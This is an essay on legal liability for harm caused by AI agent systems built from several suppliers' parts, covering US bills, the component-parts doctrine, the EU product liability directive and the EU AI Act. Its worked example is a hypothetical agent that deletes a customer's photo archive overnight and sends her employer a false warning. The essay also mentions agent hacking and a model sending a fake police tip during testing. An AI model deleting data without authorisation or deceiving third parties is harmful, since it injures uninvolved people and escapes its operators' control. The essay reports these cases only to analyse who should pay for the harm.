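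A company could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. If one company trained a model and another developed it further, a victim could collect full compensation from either, provided both met the definition of a frontier developer. The companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

The act would exempt everyone further along the chain, including businesses that "wrap, orchestrate, or otherwise integrate" a model into a product. It would also exempt cloud companies, component suppliers and end users. All of them would remain liable under ordinary law. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a product-liability bill that covers distributors and deployers.

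The comparison with blasting fits in that a small group of companies does something that remains dangerous even when they are careful. But courts normally decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by looking at the activity, not at how much harm it caused. Under this bill, a company whose model caused $900 million in property damage would face the ordinary rules, while one whose model caused $1.1 billion would be strictly liable for all of it. The computing threshold creates a similar problem, because a company that trained an equally dangerous model more efficiently could fall below it. The figure is in brackets in the bill, so a legislature can choose another.

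### Two proposals in Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, the hacking bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary of the bill. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against developers and operators, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which her announcement calls a discussion draft (Targeted News Service). The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. That matters for people like the photo shop's customer, who has no contract with the model maker.

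| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be liable | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers of AI agents |
| For what | Hacking by agents | Harm that agents cause |
| Standard for developers | They lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Liability even with reasonable care |
| Standard for operators | They knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | The proposal is aimed at developers |
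| Is reasonable care a defense for developers? | In effect, yes | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | Announced in late September, not law | Released on October 7 as a draft, not law |

Roll Call reports that Hawley described the Senate bill as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Developer liability would be easier to establish under the standard in 葉's summary, because "should have known" is a negligence standard, while recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. After the Hugging Face intrusion, few developers of capable models could argue that they had no reason to expect hacking, so most disputes would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. A developer with good safeguards and an operator who suspected nothing would both escape liability, so Weil's gap would remain in those cases.

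The CLAIM draft would close that gap, at least for developers who can pay. Stanciuc writes that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft's effect on an assembled system would depend heavily on who counts as an agent's developer, since the photo shop's model maker sold only a model.

Reports conflict on whether the senators have introduced their bill. Graham wrote on October 1 that they had, but a day later LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. The bill's prospects are uncertain in any case, because most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China.

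An earlier Senate discussion draft covers more kinds of harm. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, a March 2026 summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists property damage, financial harm and injury to reputation alongside physical injury. Developers would face claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty. A deployer who substantially modified a product would also count as a developer.

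### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration has resisted new safety rules and wants lawsuits to discipline AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On September 29, 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

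Bessent told Congress that month that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That is close to the case for strict liability, which goes further than existing negligence law. The threat of lawsuits deters a company only if somebody could win one, so if the administration means what Bessent said, it needs a new statute or a series of ambitious court decisions.

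On October 9 the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, an act similar to the photo shop's false warning to an employer. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

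Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards, which would settle part of the accountability question by treating AI systems as products. Courts have begun to move that way. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a product-liability claim against a chatbot developer go forward. That ruling did not find the developer liable, and the claimant in such a case still has to prove that the product was defective.

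### Who can pay

The freelancer has no money, and the shop may not have $60,000 to spare. A large model maker could pay that sum easily. It could also spread the cost over all its customers, which makes it a good insurer of small losses even when it did nothing wrong.

Model makers use contracts to avoid answering for their models. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers push responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. A common clause caps what a customer can recover. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service over the previous twelve months. Another common clause is an indemnity, in which the customer promises to cover the supplier's losses if an outsider sues.

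Suppose the photo shop's freelancer had paid the model maker $300 over the year under a contract with both clauses. The cap would limit what the freelancer could recover from the maker to $300. The injured customer did not sign the contract, so the cap would not apply to her, and she could claim the full $60,000 from the maker if it were liable. The maker could then demand the $60,000 from the freelancer under the indemnity, but would collect almost nothing.

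If the freelancer had been a large consulting firm, the indemnity would have worked, shifting the model maker's strict liability to the integrator. The Institute's model bill therefore voids such indemnities for catastrophic harm and bars contracts from forcing victims into arbitration. The Senate draft of March 2026 would refuse to enforce terms that unreasonably limit liability. Letting companies agree on who bears a loss has some merit, because the integrator may know better how to prevent it, but only if the integrator can negotiate, which a freelancer who clicks "accept" on standard terms does not do.

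Insurance might not cover the smaller parties either. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest exclusion to a shop's general liability policy can refuse claims for property damage and for injuries such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including the professional cover that a freelancer might buy. The shop or freelancer might not notice the exclusion until someone makes a claim against them.

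The model maker may also be unable to pay for very large losses. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability beyond that amount doesn't deter it further. Weil suggested a partial remedy in a 2024 article. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe, while the company can still pay them.

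### What the model maker can see and control

The maker of a rented model can see part of the finished system, though critics object that it sees none of it. They argue that the maker trained a model that thousands of customers use to draft letters, and did not know that one of them had connected it to a deletion command. But if the photo shop's scaffold works like Codex, it sends the full prompt to the maker's servers with every call. On the night of the deletion, those servers would have received a list of tools that included deletion, an instruction with no limits, and a note recommending the removal of large archives. An automatic monitor might have stopped the run then.

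But the prompt would not have shown whether the archive was the customer's only copy, or whether a person had to approve each deletion before the scaffold carried it out. The same reply from the model can be harmless in one system and ruinous in another. Railway's 48-hour delay makes a deletion command reversible without any change to the model. Closer monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because a distant company examines the private records of every shop's customers. An operator can avoid that monitoring by switching between suppliers, as the operator of the Matplotlib agent did.

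A second objection is that the integrator and operator make the choices that matter most. If the model maker pays for everything, a shop has as little reason to make its yearly check as it would under a shared levy, and the maker must add $6 to its price instead of $3. The maker could offer a discount to shops that switch off deletion, if it could verify the setting. A court could instead reduce the maker's share when an operator was careless, but it would then again have to investigate who was careless.

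Openly released models are a harder problem because the company can't monitor what people do with them or withdraw them. Once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run the model on their own machines and remove its safety training. The Institute's bill would still hold the company liable for five years after release, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. This is a more lenient standard than the bill sets for models that their makers still control. Such liability can influence how a company trains and tests a model and whether it publishes it, but not what people do with it after release.

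葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that these models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. 葉 also reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American court could order a foreign developer to pay for harm from such a model, but collecting the money would be harder.

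Broad liability might also discourage companies from supplying useful models, though this risk is often overstated for commercial models, whose makers can raise prices to cover it. A shop that values a system at $20 will still buy it if the maker adds $3 for liability, as long as the total price stays within $20. A developer who gives a model away has to cover the $3 itself, and may stop publishing. Commercial makers have a stronger objection if courts charge them for harm that resulted mostly from permissions someone else granted, because their prices would then include the cost of other people's carelessness.

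ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, giving companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Companies with less to fear from lawsuits might be more open about what goes wrong. But if the model maker were immune, the photo shop's customer could not recover damages from the defendant most likely to have money.

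### The photo shop's model maker

Most of these proposals would not help her. Her loss is far below the Institute's threshold, even though the bill adds up property damage over twelve months. To reach it at $20,000 an archive, the model would have to destroy more than 50,000 archives in a year, and a court would have to accept that digital pictures are property. The Hawley-Murphy bill would not apply because nobody hacked anything. The Senate draft of March 2026 covers her kinds of loss, and the CLAIM draft might cover her if the model maker counted as the developer of an agent.

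The least-cost-avoider argument can favor holding different parties responsible depending on whether it is applied to one shop or to many. In a few minutes, the freelancer could have switched off deletion and limited the email connector to addresses that customers had given for reminders. The model maker could not have protected this one shop with less effort. Across thousands of shops, though, training the model to ask before it deletes may well take less effort than relying on thousands of freelancers to remember the same settings. A court hearing one case sees the comparison for one shop, while a legislature writing a general rule has more reason to compare the effort across all of them.

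It may also be unclear which company made "the model". Suppose the freelancer had changed suppliers at the start of the sixth week. The first company's model had written the note that recommended removing large archives, and the second company's model read the note and requested the deletion. The second company would be paying for a plan that its model found in a file, and the first for an act that took place after the freelancer had left. The injured customer cannot see either company's logs, and she would have to know about the switch before she could choose which company to sue.

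## The view that all suppliers are liable together

Joint and several liability would let the customer collect all $60,000 from any supplier that contributed to her loss, so she would not have to pick the right company. The suppliers would then divide the cost among themselves. Supporters argue that the suppliers are far better placed to do this because they wrote the parts, keep the logs and have contracts with one another. The customer has only a missing archive and a suspended job to go on, and she may not know how many companies were involved until she sues.

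### Dividing $60,000 when one party cannot pay

Suppose a court assigns 40% of the loss to the freelancer, 30% to the shop, 20% to the storage company that supplied the connector, and 10% to the model maker. The evidence for such percentages may be hard to get, but assume for now that they are correct.

The freelancer's share is $24,000, but the freelancer has no money. If everyone pays only their own share, the shop owes $18,000, the storage company $12,000 and the model maker $6,000, so the customer receives $36,000.

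Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full $60,000. If the three solvent parties then spread the missing share in proportion to their own, a party with share $s_i$ pays

$$\frac{s_i}{1-0.40} \times 60{,}000,$$

which makes $30,000 for the shop, $20,000 for the storage company and $10,000 for the model maker.

In some legal systems, a party that has paid the customer can recover from each of the others only their own share, so whoever pays first also bears the missing share. A model maker that paid her $60,000 would get back $18,000 and $12,000 and bear the remaining $30,000, five times its own share.

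| Rule | Shop | Storage company | Model maker | Customer's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $18,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share spread in proportion | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, model maker pays first and bears the gap | $18,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

The choice of rule also affects how the defendants argue. When each pays only its own share, every percentage point of blame they shift to the freelancer saves them a total of $600, which the customer loses. All three therefore have a reason to blame the one party that can't pay. Under joint and several liability, blaming the freelancer saves them nothing as a group, so they may argue about their own conduct instead.

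But the rule applies only to parties who are already liable for the same harm. A court can make the model maker cover part of the freelancer's share only if the model maker is also liable, and American law gives the suppliers of parts a strong defense.

### The American rule on component parts

McArthur Davis unloaded finished parts from a press line at Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis. The line had six presses from Komatsu and a master control panel from Orii, whose engineers had drawn the layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press came with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything interrupted it. The layout placed a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In September 1996, Davis reached between the posts of the switched-off curtain to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line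 from the master panel, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

This case is a close physical parallel to a system assembled from AI tools. The presses, the robot and the light curtain each worked, but the combination was dangerous. Davis settled with Orii and pursued Komatsu, but the criticism from Davis's own expert was clearly of the line and not of the press as a separate machine. The trial court rejected the claims against Komatsu. A federal appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee whether the state had a component parts doctrine, and *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) held that it did.

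The court adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1997 summary of American law. Under section 5, a commercial supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

1. The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

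Under the official comments, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps to change the product so that the part fits, or plays a large role in deciding which part to use. Making a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough. The seller of a sound part also generally has no duty to warn people about dangers in the finished product, as an article from The Florida Bar explains.

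The main reason for the rule is that, without it, each supplier would have to hire experts to study products that other companies had designed. One federal court, quoted by the Supreme Court of Tennessee, rejected the case for suing everyone because it thought this cost outweighed the benefit of giving injured people "an additional pocket to look to for recovery". By the Tennessee court's count, every court that had considered the rule by 2001 had adopted it, and the notes to CACI No. 1208, a standard jury instruction in California, restate it in nearly the same terms. The outcomes of cases are less uniform. Fischer (2002) found that, on the surface, cases about suppliers of parts and materials "often appear confused and contradictory".

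Under this doctrine, the freelancer is liable to the photo shop's customer, having chosen and connected every part. The model maker sells the same access to everyone and never discussed the shop's system with anyone. Its position would be different if it had sent engineers to help design the system.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway applied the doctrine to AI in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a Florida case brought by a mother whose son had killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The mother alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to the product and supplied computing infrastructure the product could not have existed without. Publishing similar technology would not have been enough. Google replied that it had made no component part of the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google,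 AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that alleging a close technical partnership can be enough for a claim against a supplier to proceed.

### When software chooses the parts

The doctrine assumes that some business has designed the finished product and is liable for it. If the photo shop's scaffold searches a directory and connects to an outside debt-collection agent, no business has reviewed that combination. The updates in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were harmless alone and failed only in pairs. If two suppliers had written such a pair and software had combined them, the customer could not show that either part was defective or that either supplier had taken part in the integration. Both routes under section 5 would fail, and she would be left with a negligence claim against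 whoever ran the system.

Courts could stretch the doctrine to cover such cases, for example by relying on the comment about deciding which part to use. A company whose software ranks outside services and picks one has arguably played a large role in that decision. The comment was written with engineers and purchasing departments in mind, so a court would first have to treat the program's choice as the company's own, much as the Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as Air Canada's. Even then, only the supplier of the selecting software would be liable, because the supplier of the selected service would not have decided anything.

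Another approach is to treat a missing safeguard as a defect in the part itself. A command that deletes a customer's archive immediately, without asking for confirmation, may be unsafe in almost any system, and Railway's later 48-hour delay suggests that a safer design was feasible. But American precedents are not encouraging. In a Tennessee case decided before *Davis*, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The furnace's maker had known of the installation plans, but the court held that failing to protect people from a pit that someone else designed does not make a furnace defective.

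The argument about the burden of checking is much weaker for rented models than for presses. Komatsu would have had to send an expert to Memphis to study the line, whereas the photo shop's model maker received the instruction and the list of tools with every call. This difference is a good reason for courts or legislators to narrow the doctrine for online services, but it doesn't apply to a storage company that receives only a valid request to delete a file.

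### The European directive

European Union law is more favorable to the customer here. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm that defective products cause to individuals. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the buyer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers.

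The new rules apply to products that reach the market or go into service from December 9, 2026. The original text covered products marketed after December 9 and left those marketed before that date under the old rules, so neither set of rules covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this error by moving the start one day earlier.

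Member states also have to write the directive into national law by December 9. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Victims usually can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so they need the national law.

Suppose the photo shop is in a European country that has passed the law, and its system first runs in January 2027. The parties' positions would probably be as follows.

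| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Freelancer | Manufacturer of the whole system |
| Shop | Possibly also a manufacturer, because it had the system made and put it to use |
| Model maker | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model is defective and makes the system defective |
| Storage and email companies | Liable on the same condition for their connectors and connected services |
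| Scaffold volunteers | Exempt |

The volunteers are exempt because the directive does not apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer who builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects, so the freelancer takes on responsibility for the volunteers' code by using it. The exemption ends if the volunteers charge for the software. It also ends if they take users' personal data in exchange, unless they use the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

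The notes file probably has no manufacturer. The directive distinguishes software from information and excludes the content of digital files, so nobody is strictly liable, as for a product, for the line recommending the removal of large archives, though the line is still relevant as evidence.

#### Integration within the manufacturer's control

A component maker is liable under the directive if someone integrated or connected its part "within the manufacturer's control". The manufacturer here is the maker of the finished product, and it has control if it makes the connection itself or authorizes or consents to someone else making it. The freelancer connected the storage and email services by hand, so the condition is met.

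The law is less clear if the scaffold finds a service on its own. Under the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. The freelancer could argue that a directory search only makes a connection technically possible. The customer would reply that switching on automatic connection goes further, because the system then connects without anyone else deciding that it should. The directive does not settle this. If the freelancer won, the customer could still claim against the maker of the outside service, but only if that service was itself a defective product.

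One of the directive's examples suggests that advertising may matter too. A maker that presents its television as including a video app is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's developer, even if the user has to download the app from the developer's website. A company that advertised a scaffold as including an email connector could likewise be liable for defects in the connector.

#### Defects that appear only in combination

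A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it, and any ability it has to learn or acquire new features. The introductory notes add that a manufacturer who designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable" when that behavior causes harm.

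The first consequence is that the customer can sue the manufacturer of the whole system without finding a faulty part. A system that deletes private archives to save money lacks the safety that people expect, even if each part works as advertised. The second is that a part may be defective because of what it foreseeably does in combination with others. If a maker advertises a model for use with outside tools, the model has to be reasonably safe when connected to a deletion command. This fits the facts of an assembled system much better than section 5 does.

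Component makers still have a defense that resembles the American doctrine. They are not liable if they prove that the defect results from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. The photo shop's model maker would cite the freelancer's decision to leave deletion on and run the system every night without supervision. This defense might well succeed, but the model maker would have to prove it, whereas an American claimant would have to prove the supplier's participation.

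Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. After the experiments of 2024 to 2026, a model maker would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the danger of an open-ended goal in a feedback loop.

#### Substantial modification

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it to use becomes its manufacturer. Unless a product-safety rule sets a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. Retraining a rented model to pressure debtors might qualify, but connecting it to storage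 rarely would, because model makers expect their customers to connect tools.

According to the directive's introductory notes, continuous learning can also substantially modify an AI system. A product modified in this way counts as newly marketed or newly in service, which could matter for scaffolds that rewrite their own instructions and could bring an older system under the new rules. Without such a change, parts of the same supply chain may fall under different laws. A model released in November 2026 could remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product, while the system built on it the following January falls under the new one.

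#### Proof

The customer still has to prove her damage, the defect and the link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. It must then presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, which might include some duties under the EU AI Act.
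- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If she has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for her and she shows that what she alleges is likely, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both. She does not have to explain how the model works. The defendants can rebut any of these presumptions.

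When several parties are liable for the same damage, she can hold them jointly and severally liable. A third party's carelessness does not reduce what a liable company owes her, so the model maker could not pay her less because the shop's owner had stopped reading the notes. Her own carelessness can reduce the sum, and the defendants would presumably ask why she kept no copies of her pictures.

### Why the archive counts and the lost pay does not

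The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The third category is new and fits the archive well. Compensation includes the cost of restoring deleted files, so the customer could claim her $20,000. She could not claim it if she could restore the pictures from a backup for free.

She would also have no claim if she used the archive for work, because the directive excludes data that has any professional use. It excludes other property only if the use is purely professional, so a camera that she uses both at weddings for pay and on family holidays is covered, but an archive with the same mixture of pictures is not. PocketOS could not have claimed for its rental database because the data was commercial and, separately, because the victim was a company.

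The customer's $40,000 in lost pay is harder to claim, because the directive covers lost income only when it results from one of the listed kinds of damage, such as an injury that keeps someone off work. She lost her pay because her employer believed a false message. According to the introductory notes, neither purely economic losses nor breaches of privacy trigger liability by themselves. She would have a better claim if the accusation had caused a medically recognized illness and she had lost income because of it.

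ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, likewise says that companies selling AI agents under their own brands will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money that an agent loses. Lost money is the most likely harm for many users of agents.

The directive therefore covers at most a third of the photo shop customer's loss. If all four parties were liable for the archive in the same shares as before, the solvent ones would owe her $12,000 without joint liability and $20,000 with it. To recover the other $40,000, she would have to rely on national negligence or defamation rules, which the directive does not affect.

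### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped the customer recover her lost pay by making claims based on fault easier to bring. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did. Each country would still have decided which losses deserve compensation, so the directive would have made her case easier to prove without giving her a new right to damages.

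The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI rules in Paris, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble. The European Parliament's timeline of the file, *AI liability directive*, records that one of Parliament's committees had called the law premature and unnecessary. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official that October.

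A year later, the Parliament argued about whether to bring it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the center-right Arba Kokalari, who thinks the AI Act already provides enough rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that another member, Brando Benifei, answered that point in an interview by saying that fines under the AI Act punish companies but do not compensate victims. Benifei is right about the photo shop's customer, who would still be out $40,000 even if a regulator fined every company in the chain.

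The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison supports strict liability for a product with one manufacturer. Liability is harder to assign in an assembled system, as it would be if the charger, the cable and the phone came from different companies and each worked with everything else.

### Two American bills

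The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It covers financial injury, reputational injury and property damage, so both of the customer's losses would count. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill defines "developer" broadly enough to include a freelancer who codes an automation around someone else's model.

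The shop, as deployer, would be liable in its own right only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. But if the developer is insolvent, or a court can't reach it, the deployer may be held liable in its place. In the example, the shop could then owe the freelancer's entire $24,000, or $42,000 in total if it was also liable for its own share. This is somewhat reasonable, because the shop chose the freelancer and could have asked about insurance. The shop could demand the money back from the freelancer, but would probably recover little or nothing.

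The bill works less well when there are several developers. It refers throughout to "the developer", as if each system had only one. When a developer and a deployer share fault, it makes them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each caused. This is close to a contradiction, since joint and several liability normally means that each party is liable for the whole harm. If courts took "portion" literally, the customer could again have to collect a separate share from each party.

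Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, is clearer on this point. It proposes that states make every developer, distributor and deployer in a powerful model's value chain jointly and severally liable if the model is defective and their conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm. Courts would divide the cost according to each party's contribution to the harm and the defect, its access to information about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Considering access to information would tend to raise the developer's share. Contracts could not make smaller firms reimburse the developer, and the freelancer would not count as the model's manufacturer just for writing prompts or connecting the model in expected ways.

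However, the bill's joint liability applies only if the model was defective. One factor in deciding this is whether a person had a realistic chance to understand and stop what the model was doing. That factor favors the customer, because the deletion happened at night with nobody watching. The model maker would answer that approval steps belong in the scaffold and that the freelancer could have added one. If a jury agreed and found that the model was not defective, nobody would be jointly liable under the bill. The storage company may fall outside the bill altogether, because it neither supplied nor deployed a model.

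| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to new products from December 9, 2026 | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Model for state legislatures |
| What triggers liability | A defective product or component | A defective AI system or a careless developer | A defective frontier model |
| Full sum from any liable party? | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
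| Lost archive | Covered if purely private | Covered | Depends on state law |
| Lost pay | Probably not covered | Covered | Depends on state law |

None of the three fully solves the problem of parts that are harmful only together. The directive comes closest, because the assembled system can count as the defective product under it. The two American bills assume that the system or model has an identifiable maker.

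### Paying for someone else's share

Businesses object to joint and several liability because a party with a small share of the fault can have to pay a large share of the damages. The model maker in the example caused a tenth of the harm. It pays $10,000 if the others share the gap, $30,000 if they don't, and all $60,000 if the shop and the storage company fail too. The rule also gives claimants a reason to search for a small fault in the richest company, since a company with a 1% share can be made to pay everything. Many American states have restricted the rule for reasons like these, and some apply it only to defendants who bear at least half of the fault. In the photo shop's case, no defendant who can pay bears that much, so the customer would again recover $36,000.

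Supporters reply that no rule can recover the $24,000 from the freelancer. Either the customer loses it or the others pay it, and the customer is the only one who had no part in the system. The shop chose the freelancer. The suppliers accepted the freelancer's money, or at least the freelancer's account, and could have asked for proof of insurance. That argument seems to me stronger against the shop than against the suppliers.

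 A model maker with thousands of small customers cannot interview each of them.

A supplier can raise its price to cover its liability. If one shop in 10,000 causes a $60,000 loss each year, a 10% share costs the model maker 60 cents per shop, and its part of the missing share adds another 40 cents. A large supplier can easily afford that. A small company that sells a connector to a hundred shops and bears a 20% share faces an average cost of $2 per shop, including its part of the missing share, but a single $20,000 bill could put it out of business, and its insurance may exclude AI.

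In the European Union, a manufacturer that integrates a small firm's software can agree not to seek reimbursement from the firm if the software proves defective. The injured person can still claim the full sum from the small firm, because no contract can limit her rights, so the agreement protects the firm only if she collects from someone else first.

Critics also doubt that suppliers can choose their partners when software makes the connections. A storage company may not know which model or scaffold produced a request. Supporters answer that the company could refuse deletion requests from systems whose operators have not registered insurance, just as it refuses requests with a wrong password. That would protect customers, but it would also shut out some careful freelancers who can't afford the premium.

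A legislature could instead limit each party's total bill to twice its own share. In the basic example the limit changes nothing, because the model maker's $10,000 bill is below its $12,000 limit and the other two are also under theirs. If the shop went bankrupt as well, the storage company would pay at most $24,000 and the model maker at most $12,000, and the customer would again be $24,000 short.

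The directive allows countries to cover such gaps with compensation schemes when a liable party is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue. In the original example, a fund limited to missing shares would pay $24,000 rather than $60,000, and the three solvent parties would pay only for their own part in the harm. If a levy on suppliers financed the fund, careful companies would still pay for insolvent ones, but in small, regular amounts they could plan for.

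## The view that regulators should assign duties in advance

A lawsuit can only divide up a loss that has already happened, such as the photo shop customer's lost pictures. A fifth view is that regulators should try to prevent such losses by telling each supplier in advance what to test, what to document and what to pass on to the next company in the chain. The model maker would have to explain how its model responds to vague instructions. The freelancer would have to take that into account before letting the system delete anything, and the shop would have to keep somebody watching it. The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind, but most of its relevant duties have not taken effect yet and may never apply to a photo shop.

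### When rules work better than lawsuits

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should rely on safety rules instead of the threat of lawsuits. He argued that rules work better if the people who cause harm cannot pay for it, if their victims are unlikely to sue, or if the regulator knows more about the danger than the people causing it. All three conditions plausibly hold for the photo shop. The freelancer has no money, the customer may never learn that a language model wrote to her employer, and the owner has never heard of the research on such systems.

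Suppose the freelancer could pay at most $2,000. The $2 yearly check of permissions saves an average of $3 for someone who would have to pay the whole $60,000, but only 10 cents for the freelancer. Now suppose the law requires the check, an inspector examines 1 system in 100 each year, and the fine for skipping the check is $500. The average yearly cost of skipping it, in dollars, is then

$$0.01 \times 500 = 5,$$

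which is more than the check costs. The fine is small enough for the freelancer to pay, and it falls due whether or not anybody has lost anything.

Inspections also cost money, whereas lawsuits cost nothing until somebody is hurt. Across the 10,000 shops, the checks save $10,000 a year more than they cost, so the 100 inspections are worth making only if each costs less than $100. Nobody could properly examine an assembled system for that amount. A regulator therefore has good reason to concentrate on uses where the harm is larger or more likely, as the EU roughly did.

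Rules can also require suppliers to share information that others would otherwise lack. It would have taken PocketOS's hosting company, for example, almost no effort to warn its customers about what a token could do.

### Three roles in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to companies that supply general-purpose models, companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, who use those systems. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the language model that the freelancer rented. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model therefore combines a regulated model with a regulated system, and that different companies may be responsible for each. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that sell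 into the EU, so an American company that sells its model there has to comply.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required model providers to document how they trained and tested a model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

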